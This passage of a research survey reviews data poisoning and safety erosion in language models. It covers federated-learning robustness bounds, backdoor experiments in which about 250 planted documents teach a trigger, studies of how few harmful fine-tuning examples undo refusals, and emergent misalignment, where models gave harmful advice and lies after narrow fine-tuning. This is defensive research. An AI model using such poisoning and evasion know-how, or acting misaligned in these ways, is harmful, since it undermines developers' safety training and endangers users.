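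The proof resembles the example with five numbers. It sets up two groups of workers, either of which could be the honest one. Once f/n reaches the breakdown point, the two groups' best models can be arbitrarily far apart without violating the assumption about G and B, and whatever model the server returns is then far from at least one of them.

An experiment on handwritten digits agreed with the theory. The team gave each of ten honest workers images of a single digit and added one to nine Byzantine workers. Four robust rules, all combined with nearest neighbour mixing, failed to converge once more than about a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. The experiment used a simple classifier, and the theorem assumes strongly convex losses, which have a single bowl-shaped minimum. Language models don't have losses of this kind. For other smooth losses, the team could only bound how close training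 gets to a point where the average honest gradient is zero, and such a point may not be a good model.

These results also bound an average loss, so they could hold for a model that had become badly unsafe on rare dangerous requests.

### Is a client with bad data as harmful as a Byzantine one?

A client whose chat logs happen to be toxic trains on them correctly and reports the result faithfully. Researchers call this data poisoning even when no one intended it. It is a weaker kind of failure than a Byzantine one, so a developer might reasonably expect a better guarantee against it.

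For training error, there is hardly any improvement to be had. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, studied smooth losses on which gradient descent reliably makes progress towards the minimum. They showed that f clients with arbitrary bad data force an error of at least the order of

(f/n) · (ζ²/μ)

where ζ² bounds the variance of gradients between honest workers and μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. They then showed that a trimmed mean, with each worker smoothing its gradients over time, achieves an error of the same order against fully Byzantine workers. The lower bound works because a client with bad data can hold exactly the data that an unusual honest client might hold. The server then faces the same ambiguity as with the number 6, without anyone sending a false message.

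Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, found a gap when they looked at generalization, the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. They measured it through uniform stability, which is the most that the loss on any test example can change when one honest training example changes. For convex losses and a near-optimal aggregation rule, misbehaving workers add instability on the order of

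- f/(n−f) if they have bad data, and
- at least √(f/(n−2f)) if they are Byzantine and f is at least n/3.

With 30 workers, 14 of whom misbehave, the first expression is 14/16 = 0.875 and the second is √(14/2) ≈ 2.65. With 10 misbehaving, they are 0.5 and 1. These figures show how the gap grows but are not predicted error rates, because they leave out the constants and the factors for step size, number of steps and maximum gradient, which are the same for both expressions.

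Byzantine workers do the extra damage because they can watch the messages and change their behaviour as soon as one honest example changes, which makes the final model extremely sensitive to that example. A client with bad data has a dataset that was fixed before training, and the loss function limits how large its gradients can be. These limits do little to help estimate the direction of a training step, so the training errors match. Farhadkhani's team also let workers draw fresh examples at each step, so there was no fixed training set to overfit.

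When fewer than a third of workers misbehave, as a developer would hope, the gap between bad data and Byzantine workers is unproved. Boudou and colleagues have an upper bound of order √(f/(n−f)) for f Byzantine workers out of n, but no strong matching lower bound. With 3 of 30 workers misbehaving, the expressions are 0.11 for bad data and at most 0.33 for Byzantine workers. In simulations with 15 workers, a Byzantine attack did more damage than the worst bad data even at low fractions of misbehaving workers, but it remains open whether the difference is a constant factor or grows.

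Their practical suggestion is to use cryptographic proofs that each client computed its update from a dataset it committed to in advance. A Byzantine client could then do harm only through bad data. The proofs would do nothing about naturally occurring harm, since a client that honestly trains on toxic chat logs would pass the check.

Robust rules may even be the wrong choice for bad labels. Peng and Li (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, proved that when some workers have corrupted labels and the workers' data differ enough, the plain average has a smaller worst-case error than leading robust rules. The five numbers show how this can happen. If the 6 is bad, the honest average is 1, so the plain average of 2 is off by 1 and the trimmed mean is exactly right. If the 6 is honest and one of the 1s is bad, the plain average is off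 by 0.25 and the trimmed mean by 1.25. The plain average's worst error is therefore 1, compared with 1.25 for the trimmed mean, provided that a bad worker can't send anything much larger than 6. Wrong labels on real examples usually can't produce unlimited gradients, whereas a Byzantine worker can send any value.

### Counting clients and counting examples

All of these bounds count bad clients, whereas surveys of chat logs and preference labels count bad examples. Suppose that 1% of examples are bad, that they fall independently, and that each client holds 500 examples. The chance that a client has at least one bad example is

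1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

| Share of bad examples | Clients with 50 examples | Clients with 500 | Clients with 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 92.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If every client with a bad example counts as Byzantine, then the Byzantine share f/n is 99.3% in the central case, and the theory gives no guarantee. With 500 examples per client, keeping that share below one half would require fewer than about 0.14% of examples to be bad. Flagged messages are far more common than that in real chat logs.

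Counting these clients as Byzantine is too harsh, since 99% of each one's data is fine, but if they are counted as honest, robust aggregation may not remove the harm. Suppose that each client's update is (1−ε)g_i + εb, where g_i comes from its good examples and b is a harmful direction that all the clients share. The average, the median and the trimmed mean of these updates all contain the full εb. The median and trimmed mean don't remove it because they discard unusual values, and εb is present in every update.

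The formal guarantee still holds in this case, with zero Byzantine workers (f = 0). Under it, the output is close to the average of the honest workers' updates, but that average includes the effect of the harmful examples. The Byzantine model therefore has to either classify nearly every worker as Byzantine or treat the harm as part of the target.

Farhadkhani's team extended the theory to cover this situation. In their version, f of the n clients can have entirely bad data, and every other client has b bad examples out of m. They proved that the best achievable error is of order

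(f/n) · (ζ²/μ) + (b/m) · (σ²/μ)

where σ² is the variance of the gradients between examples within a client. Setting n to 1 and f to 0 gives ordinary centralised training on a partly bad dataset. The second term doesn't contain ζ, so when clients differ a lot from one another, a given fraction of bad data does more damage in the worst case if a few clients hold all of it.

To achieve this bound, clients must trim as well as the server. Each client must compute a gradient for each of its examples, discard the b largest and b smallest values for each parameter, and send the average of the rest to the server, which trims again. Each client also needs a b at least as large as the number of bad examples it holds. If 1% of examples are bad, clients with 500 examples have five bad ones on average, but among a thousand such clients a handful would have twelve or more.

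Trimming within a client carries a further risk for alignment. If dangerous requests make up 1% of a client's conversations, good refusals may be as unusual as harmful replies, and trimming could remove those refusals. The bound allows this because it covers only average loss. If most replies to dangerous requests are harmful, the local contamination rate is above one half, however small b/m is.

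### What happens when every client has a little bad data

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) tested clients who follow the procedure but have picked up bad examples from public sources. Ten clients trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2 on question answering. The bad examples taught the models a backdoor, which means giving a particular unwanted output whenever a certain trigger appears in the input. The paper's attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce this output, so it isn't comparable with rates of compliance with harmful requests.

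Bad examples were still harmful when spread thinly. When 10% of the data was bad and scattered through the whole training set, the rate was between 93% and 99.5%, and accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. With only 2% bad data in every client, the rate was above 70%. With the bad share fixed at 10%, the rate was under 1% when one client in ten had bad data and over 60% when four in ten did.

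They then tried three defences. Krum and FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in the updates, kept the rate close to zero as long as fewer than half the clients were affected, but lowered accuracy by one or two points. Both failed when more than half were affected. FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before applying a robust rule, gave weak protection throughout.

The defences failed around the theory's one-half limit, even though each affected client's data was mostly good. This supports the Byzantine model, since the outcome depended on whether affected clients were a majority. But at the rates of harmful examples found in chat logs, nearly all clients of ordinary size would be affected, which is above the limit where the defences failed.

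Detection also depends on when the server inspects updates. The team used the difference between affected and clean clients to measure how strongly the combined update pointed in the backdoor's direction. This signal rose quickly, peaked within the first 20 rounds or so, and then faded, because once the model had learned the backdoor, the bad examples no longer produced large gradients. If a server inspected only late updates, affected and clean clients would look much alike.

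The harmful data in this experiment was still planted, even though the clients were honest. An adversary designs backdoor examples to share one trigger and one output, so their effects add up. Toxic conversations and mistaken labels are more varied. They may still push the model in a common direction, such as toward answering when it should refuse, but the experiment doesn't show how closely their effects align.

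*FedDetox*, by Zhu and colleagues, comes closer to natural harm. They started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that already refused most direct harmful requests, and trained it with DPO across ten clients on the mixture mentioned earlier, in which 40% of the prompts were harmful. In each of 100 rounds, the server chose two clients and averaged their updates. A robust rule could not have helped with this design, because with two updates the condition f < n/2 allows no bad clients.

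On AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 10.8% to 30.8%. The team had trained the on-device classifier to imitate a much larger safety model. Discarding the examples it flagged lowered the rate only to 25.6%. Replacing them with pairs in which a refusal was preferred and the original harmful answer was rejected lowered it to 14.0%.

| Test (lower is safer) | Original model | Trained on the mixture | With replacement |
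|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests (AdvBench) | 10.8% | 30.8% | 14.0% |
| Unsafe prompts in XSTest | 24.0% | 44.0% | 25.0% |
| Jailbreaks refined by another program (TAP) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% |
| Fixed jailbreak prompts (DAN) | 83.6% | 78.5% | 74.8% |

In the last row, by contrast, the model trained on the harmful mixture was slightly harder to jailbreak with fixed prompts than the original. A threshold breakdown point for this model would therefore depend on the test, since 40% bad data crosses a ten-point threshold on the first three tests but not on the fourth. Training on the mixture also caused a large drop in factual accuracy. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was 45.8% after training on benign data alone, 33.9% after training on the mixture and 38.9% with replacement.

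Discarding undid about 5 of the 20 points of damage on AdvBench, and replacement undid about 17. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "knowledge void", meaning that removing harmful examples doesn't teach the model what to refuse. The classifier may also have missed some harmful examples, which discarding would leave in the data with nothing to counteract them. Either way, aggregation rules and filters can only remove or weaken what the clients supply, while replacement adds refusals that were never in the data. Replacement had a larger effect on the version of Qwen without instruction tuning, which complied with 62.8% of the requests initially, 58.7% after training on the mixture and 15.8% with replacement.

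The team describes the harm as unintended but had to simulate it by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in HH-RLHF and adding prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for refusals. Swapping every label makes all of these errors go in the same direction, whereas real raters get some pairs right. The 40% share is also much higher than the rate of flagged messages in chat logs. The experiment shows that clients who follow instructions can damage a shared model's safety, but not how much damage real clients' data would do.

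### When a few clients hold most of the harm

In defense of the Byzantine model, bad examples aren't distributed independently. One client may have imported an unmoderated forum, another may have a broken filter, and a third may store abusive messages because it reviews them. If 1% of examples are bad but they all belong to 2% of the clients, then f/n is 2% and the bounds apply. The bounds don't depend on intent, and Lamport's original faults included accidental ones. In this situation the Byzantine model is arguably better than Huber's, which assumes independent draws.

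The same reasoning applies to preference data if annotators are treated as clients. A few careless annotators among many careful ones would fit the Byzantine model well. But individual annotators in the PRISM dataset are inconsistent, which points more towards error spread across annotators.

Standard aggregation rules have done badly on language models even when the harm is concentrated in a few clients. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, trained Llama 2 7B with ten clients holding 500 examples each. Seven had ordinary conversations from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, and three had only harmful requests with harmful answers. With LMSYS-Chat and one of the harmful datasets, the share of responses to harmful requests that an automatic judge rated safe fell from 66% to 26%. The best of six robust rules raised it to 28%. Across all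 four combinations of datasets, no rule raised the share by more than about 5.5 points.

Ye and colleagues explain this by noting that clients with ordinary conversations and clients with harmful ones both train the model to answer directly and in detail. When the team compared the updates of ten clients with five kinds of data, the clients with harmful data formed no visible cluster, and Krum gave zero weight to two clients with harmless data.

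Client sampling probably contributed too, because only three of the ten clients took part in each round. Harmful clients would be a majority, with two or three of the three places, in 22 of the 120 possible selections, so by chance this would happen in 18% of rounds. A federation that meets the one-half limit overall can therefore violate it regularly during training.

Even a Byzantine defence that excluded every harmful client would only bring the model back to what the remaining clients' data can teach it. When all the clients had WildChat data and none was malicious, the judge rated only 43% of the responses safe. The chat logs may not be the cause, because the starting model had no safety training.

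Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, repeated the setup with Llama 3.1 8B and found the same vulnerability. With LMSYS-Chat as the ordinary data, two harmful clients in ten cut the share of responses the judge rated safe from 76% to 21%. With three harmful clients, the share fell to 15%, and the best of seven existing defences raised it to 21%.

But they disagree with Ye's team about whether the harmful updates are recognisable. They trained a simple linear classifier on labelled updates from simulated harmful and harmless clients, then used its scores to reduce the weight of suspicious clients. The best version restored the safe share to 77%. The two findings are compatible if the difference between harmful and harmless updates is real but small compared with the other variation between clients. Rules that compare updates with one another would miss such a difference, but a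 classifier trained on labelled examples could detect it.

The classifier requires clients to start from the same random initialisation as the simulated ones, and each base model needs a new classifier. More importantly for naturally occurring harm, Tao and colleagues trained and tested it on clients whose data came entirely from either the harmful collections or the ordinary ones. A client with five bad examples among 500 would produce an update very close to a harmless one. Even if the classifier could recognise it, reducing the weight of every such client would leave the server with almost no clients to learn from.

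Ye's team instead left the clients alone and, after the last round, had the server train the combined model on 1,000 examples of refusals and ordinary helpful answers written by another language model. In the case where the best robust rule reached 28%, this raised the safe share to 84%, above the 66% for training without any harmful clients. The method doesn't require knowing which clients had bad data or whether a few of them had most of it, so it could in principle be used when the harm is spread across all of them. But the team measured this result on one set of test requests, and it gives no bound on how much bad data the final training can correct for.

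## How much harmful data does it take to erode safety in fine-tuning?

Neither contamination theory nor Byzantine theory gives a figure for how much harmful data a language model can be trained on before it stops refusing harmful requests. Researchers have tried to find one by mixing openly harmful examples (dangerous requests with compliant answers) into ordinary fine-tuning data. A few hundred such examples usually undo most of a model's safety training, and in some experiments a hundred are enough. It is less clear whether the effect depends on the share of harmful examples or their number, and a guarantee has to be stated in terms of one or the other.

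In the best-known early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples, after which it complied with most harmful requests. Those ten examples were the whole training set, so the experiment couldn't show whether ordinary data would dilute their effect. Training on entirely harmless data also reduced safety, but by less.

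### Recent results without defences

Most later experimenters tested defences and trained undefended models for comparison. These baselines are the best current evidence on how much harmful data it takes to erode safety. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) safety-trained Llama 3 8B themselves, then fine-tuned it on maths word problems. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sort news articles by topic. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to summarise dialogues. In the table, an epoch is one full pass through the training data.

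| Model and ordinary task | Examples | Harmful share | Harmful count | Training length | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, maths | 1,000 | 0% | 0 | not given | 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, maths | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | not given | 16.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, maths | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | not given | 57.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, maths | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | not given | 71.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, maths | 1,500 | 10% | 150 | not given | 38.7% |
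| Llama 3 8B, maths | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | not given | 55.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, maths | 2,500 | 10% | 250 | not given | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, news | 5,000 | 0% | 0 | 3 epochs | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, news | 5,000 | 5% | 250 | 3 epochs | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, news | 5,000 | 10% | 500 | 3 epochs | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dialogues | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 3 epochs | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dialogues | 1,100 | 9.1% | 100 (direct answers) | 3 epochs | 98% |
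| Llama 3.1 8B, dialogues | 1,100 | 9.1% | 100 (red-team chats) | 3 epochs | 16% |

The last column contains three measures, so comparisons are safer within a model than between models. Ham's team used a classifier to judge 1,000 answers to held-out prompts from BeaverTails. Wang's team used a different classifier to judge answers to StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. Hu's team asked 100 AdvBench questions and counted every answer that lacked a stock refusal phrase.

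Compliance rates vary between tests, even for a single model. When fine-tuned on 5% harmful data, Wang's Qwen model complied with 73% of requests on StrongREJECT, 52% on JailbreakBench and 93% on HarmBench. All of the team's undefended models with 10% harmful data scored between 46% and 54% on JailbreakBench, so that test probably has a ceiling near 50%.

For a rise of ten percentage points, these results put the threshold breakdown point at no more than 5% for the Qwen model and no more than 10% for Ham's Llama model on 1,000 examples. Hu's experiments don't narrow this range because the attack success rate was already 95% at the lowest harmful share tested, 10% of 1,000 examples. Raising that share to 90% only increased the rate to between 97% and 99%.

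Hu and colleagues also recorded how quickly the change happened. Before fine-tuning, the models' most likely first word in reply to a harmful request was usually "I", as in "I cannot". During training on a mixture that included harmful examples, "Sure" replaced it within 10 to 15 steps for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and within 20 to 25 for Llama 2.

With this much harmful data, the choice of ordinary task made little difference to the attack success rate. The rate was between 96% and 99% when Hu's team replaced the dialogues with news classification, maths or science questions, and it was similar for three other models.

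The kind of harmful example made much more difference. In the table's last two rows, the model, the ordinary data and the number of harmful examples are the same, but the attack success rates are 98% and 16%. The set that produced the 98% rate pairs harmful requests with answers that do exactly what was asked. The other set, which raised the rate only from 4% to 16%, comes from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. The number of harmful examples is therefore a poor measure of how harmful a dataset is when the examples vary in kind, as they do in chat logs.

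Earlier safety training also changes how much harmful data it takes to erode a model's safety. Ham and colleagues varied the number of safety examples the model was trained on before fine-tuning it on 1,000 user examples.

| Safety examples seen first | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 30% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 48.1% | 78.2% | 79.8% |
| 5,000 | 3.3% | 22.8% | 61.7% | 71.1% |
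| 10,000 | 2.2% | 16.2% | 57.3% | 71.3% |

Ten times as much safety training cut the attack success rate by two thirds with 100 harmful examples, but changed it by less than nine percentage points with 500.

### Doses of 2% and below

About 5% or less of the replies in the chat logs surveyed earlier were flagged, but the experiments above tested no proportions of harmful data between zero and 5%. Bowen and colleagues had tested part of that range in 2024, with 25 to 100 harmful examples in sets of 5,000 (0.5% to 2%).

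Of these experiments, the "imperfect curation" scenario, in which news articles are accidentally one-sided, has the premise closest to naturally occurring harm. The team simulated it by having Claude 3 write questions about Joe Biden and answer them as a Fox News personality might. They mixed these answers with passages from books and trained for five epochs. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all learned a significant political bias. OpenAI's moderation system blocked the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, so the team has no result for it.

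In a second scenario, with openly harmful requests and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 became moderately harmful when no more than 2% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. OpenAI's system disabled the fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after detecting harmful behaviour. The team also tested 24 open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour from less exposure, although the Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend.

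These models are now old, but the experiment is still evidence that 100 examples in 5,000 can change a model noticeably. It is weaker evidence about the effects of careless curation, because a language model wrote every biased answer, the answers all leaned the same way, and the book passages offered little to balance them. A real news archive with a 2% excess of one-sided articles would also contain many articles from the other side.

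### Is it the share or the count?

In Ham's experiments, the dataset grew from 1,000 to 2,500 examples while the harmful share stayed at 10%, so the number of harmful examples grew from 100 to 250. The attack success rate rose from 16.2% to 63.2%. A developer could not have predicted this increase from the harmful share alone.

The number of harmful examples doesn't fully explain the results either. The rate was 57.3% with 300 harmful examples among 1,000 (30%), but 63.2% with 250 among 2,500 (10%). The difference is small and may be partly noise, since the paper gives both 16.2% and 19.5% for what appears to be the same setting. Still, if only the number of harmful examples mattered, the second rate should have been lower than the first.

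Longer training is a likely explanation. The paper's main text doesn't give the number of epochs, but if it was the same for every run, the model took two and a half times as many steps on 2,500 examples as on 1,000. Most of the extra steps were on maths problems, and training on ordinary data can also weaken safety. Ham's team measured this effect only at 1,000 examples, where the model complied with just 2.2% of requests. A run on 2,500 clean examples would show how much of the 63.2% came from longer training alone.

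*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways fine-tuning can erode safety. The model may forget its safety training as it learns a new task, and harmful examples may contradict that training. In tests on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, fine-tuning on ordinary data raised the attack success rate, and adding harmful data raised it further. Forgetting should depend mainly on how long training lasts, and the damage from harmful examples mainly on how often the model sees them.

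Hu's team derived a formula that helps to explain why the count would matter. They wanted to estimate how much one training example x damages a safety score S. Their score compares how strongly the model favours "I" over "Sure" as the first word of its reply to a harmful request. For small training steps, removing x would raise the final score by about

η · g(∇L(x)) · ∇S

averaged over the course of training. Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, ∇L(x) is the gradient of the training loss on x, g is the optimiser's adjustment to that gradient, and the second dot is a dot product. The result is positive when learning x moves the model in a direction that lowers S.

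Adding up these terms gives a rough estimate of the total damage. An ordinary example whose gradient is unrelated to refusal contributes about zero, so adding thousands of them barely changes the sum. The estimated damage depends on how many harmful examples there are, how often the model sees each one, how strongly each one weakens refusal, and how large the training steps are, but not on what share of the data is harmful.

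This also fits the exceptions. Examples that push harder against refusal, such as the direct answers and the red-team chats, do more damage at the same count. If ordinary examples push very slightly against refusal, their effects could add up over a longer run. But Hu's team use the formula to rank examples for removal, not to predict how much harmful data it takes to erode safety. The formula's error grows with the number of steps, and it no longer applies once the model has stopped refusing.

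### Near-constant counts for planted triggers

The strongest evidence that the number of harmful examples matters comes from backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, they trained models on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so larger models received more text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They added documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish, to teach the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

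The backdoor failed with 100 of these documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents supplied 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and less than a twentieth of that share, 0.00016%, for the 13-billion-parameter one.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and varied the amount of clean data between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. The attack success rate here is the share of triggered harmful requests that the model complied with. They fitted the curve

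attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. To reach a rate of 50%, the formula requires about 17 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 20 when n is 100,000. As shares, these are 1.7% and 0.02%. The team warn that other formulas could fit the same range and that small changes to the data could alter the equation, so the weak dependence on n is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

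GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly when the team taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Pushing the success rate above 80% took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how training is done. In one set of GPT-3.5 runs, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut it from 90 to 20. The order of the examples also matters. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean training afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. Huber's model and strong contamination describe only which examples are in the data, so a guarantee under either would have to hold for the worst order or specify how the developer shuffles the data.

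The main limitation in applying these results to naturally occurring harm is that all of the poisoned examples were planted with a trigger phrase. Clean data never contains that phrase, so it can't provide counterexamples to the poisoned data. Among inputs with the trigger, 100% are poisoned whether the dataset has 1,000 examples or 100,000.

In the fine-tuning sets, half of the harmful requests contained the trigger and had harmful answers, while the other half had no trigger and were refused. The models also continued to refuse harmful requests without the trigger after training. These experiments support the claim that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples can teach a model a hidden exception, but they don't show that this number erodes safety in general.

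### A theory with two regimes

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, use Huber's mixture to study how quickly a model gets worse as ε grows. They define the damage Δ as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text (lower perplexity means better prediction) compared with a model trained the same way on clean data. In their pre-training runs, Δ was roughly proportional to ε^a, where the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

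A smooth theory would instead predict an exponent of 2. Suppose that clean training ends at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. A small amount of contamination moves the parameters by about −εH⁻¹g, where H is the curvature of the bowl and g is the difference between the gradients on bad and good data. At the bottom of a bowl, the cost of a small move is proportional to the square of its length. The damage is therefore

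Δ ≈ (ε²/2) · gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

where G is the curvature of the test loss. Halving the contamination rate would cut the damage to a quarter.

To produce other exponents, Halder's team needed a model in which this smoothness fails. They chose a linear regression with P unknown coefficients and D examples, where each example carries information about only one coefficient. Some good examples are far more informative than others. The chance that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme examples. Bad examples have shifted labels.

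The procedure caps the influence of any one example. A high cap preserves the information in the largest good examples but also lets bad ones pull harder. The team calculated the damage at the best possible cap and found two regimes:

- When the number of examples per coefficient stays fixed as ε shrinks, Δ is proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).
- When there is ample data for every coefficient, Δ is proportional to ε^(2−2/q).

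For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so reducing contamination a hundredfold would reduce the damage tenfold in the first regime and a hundredfold in the second.

The difference comes from how many good examples affect the same coefficient as each bad one. On average, a coefficient receives εD/P bad examples and (1−ε)D/P good ones. With 1,000 coefficients, 1,000 examples and 1% contamination, the ten bad examples fall on about ten coefficients, each of which also receives about one good example. With 100,000 examples, each coefficient receives about 99 good examples and one bad one. The number of bad examples therefore determines how many coefficients go wrong in the smaller dataset, while the share of bad examples determines how far each coefficient moves in the larger one.

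This suggests that the experiments can be reconciled if the number of harmful examples matters where good data is sparse and their share matters where it is plentiful. A trigger is an extreme case of sparse data because it appears only in bad examples, like a coefficient that only bad examples affect. Dangerous requests in a set of maths problems are a similar case, because the maths problems don't show the model how to answer such requests safely.

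This is an analogy, since the exact results hold only for the regression model. To extend it to language models, Halder's team treat the loss as approximately bowl-shaped near the end of training and argue that limited training time acts like the cap. They also assume that the loss has many nearly flat directions and that training stops at about the point where two sources of error balance. They present these assumptions as modelling hypotheses and give some numerical evidence for the flat directions. Their experiments used larger shares of harmful data than backdoor studies do.

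Perplexity is also the wrong loss for a safety guarantee, since a model could stop refusing while predicting ordinary text almost as well as before. The squared dependence on ε requires the clean model to be at the best point for the test as well as for the training loss. A model fine-tuned on maths has no reason to be at the best point for refusing, so the harm to safety could be proportional to ε even if every loss is smooth. In the team's analysis of language models, a mismatch of this kind adds a term proportional to

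ε · T^γ

where T is training time and γ is positive. With a fixed harmful share, this term grows as training continues. The attack success rate rose in the same way in Ham's larger datasets, although that experiment measured safety and not perplexity.

### What a count law would mean for guarantees

Huber's model limits the fraction of contaminated examples, and the Byzantine model limits the fraction of faulty participants. Suppose instead that 250 harmful examples were enough to break a model's safety, regardless of dataset size. That is 5% of a dataset of 5,000, 0.25% of one of 100,000 and 0.0025% of one of 10 million. A guarantee for every contamination rate up to 1% could then hold only for datasets of fewer than 25,000 examples, since 1% of 25,000 is 250. As datasets grew, the breakdown point would approach zero, as it does for the mean.

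Under a count law, more data would make the problem worse, because each new batch adds harmful examples and brings the model closer to the limit. Under the bounds for the median and for rater labels, extra data leaves the bias unchanged. Filtering would help less than it seems to, because a filter that removes 80% of harmful examples would let the developer use only five times as much data before reaching the same count.

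A guarantee would have to limit the number of harmful examples, or set a limit on the harmful fraction ε that falls as the dataset size n rises. It would also have to fix the learning rate and number of epochs, because ten harmful examples seen five times may do as much damage as fifty seen once.

There are good reasons to doubt that a strict count law applies to harm without triggers. A larger sample from a chat log contains more refusals as well as more harmful answers. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, for example, far fewer conversations with Llama-2-13B-chat had a flagged reply than a flagged request, so doubling that data would add far more acceptable than harmful replies to dangerous requests. By contrast, in the experiments that mix harmful answers with maths problems or news articles, more ordinary data adds hardly any refusals.

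In a test closer to a mixed log, Ham's team trained the original Llama 3 8B, before any safety training, on 1,000 user examples and 1,000 safety examples together. When 10% of the user data was harmful, the attack success rate was 2.0%, compared with 16.2% for the model trained on 10,000 safety examples beforehand. When half of the user data was harmful, the rates were 15.7% and 71.3%. If half of the 1,000 safety examples were refusals, as in the team's full safety set, the mixed training data in the second case contained about 500 refusals and 500 harmful answers.

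Hu's results are less encouraging. Adding 100 safety examples to the mixture containing 100 direct harmful answers lowered the attack success rate only from 98% to 93%. With the red-team chats, the same safety examples lowered it from 16% to zero. Hu's results may differ from Ham's because Ham's refusals came from the same collection as the harmful examples and the test prompts, while Hu's came from elsewhere. Souly's team likewise found that a few correct examples can work if they closely match the bad behaviour. Between 50 and 100 examples of answering German questions in English greatly weakened the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

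Refusals in the training data can therefore offset harmful answers, but an equal number is not always enough. None of these teams varied the amount of realistic chat data, including refusals, while holding the number of harmful answers and the number of training steps fixed. That experiment is needed to tell whether the loss of safety from ordinary harmful data depends on the number of harmful answers or on their share of the training data.

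## Why do experiments report such different thresholds?

Some experiments find damage when 1% of a model's training data is bad, and others find none at 90%. Most of these experiments measure emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples. Their results depend heavily on what the researchers ask the model afterwards.

### What emergent misalignment is

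Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the results.

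In the standard test, researchers ask a model eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", many times each. Another language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Emergent misalignment is different from failing to refuse harmful requests. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and got harmful answers to harmless questions, but saw no strong change on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. A dataset can therefore be past the threshold for emergent misalignment while hardly changing the attack success rate.

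### Thresholds from 1% to none at all

Four teams have varied the share of bad examples in the training data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed right and wrong answers from the same field (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Ouyang, T and Jin used the same model and dataset size (*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, 2025). Hu, Wang and colleagues added wrong medical advice to general instructions and trained two smaller models (*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, 2025). Dubiński's team mixed insecure code with ordinary chat. Every row below is for GPT-4o except the honesty test, which is for Qwen2.5-7B.

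| Bad data | Clean data | Measurement | Lowest bad share with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | Misaligned answers to 44 prompts | 25% |
| Insecure code | Secure code | Misaligned answers to 44 prompts | 75% |
| Either of the above | Same field | An internal "toxic persona" feature | 5% |
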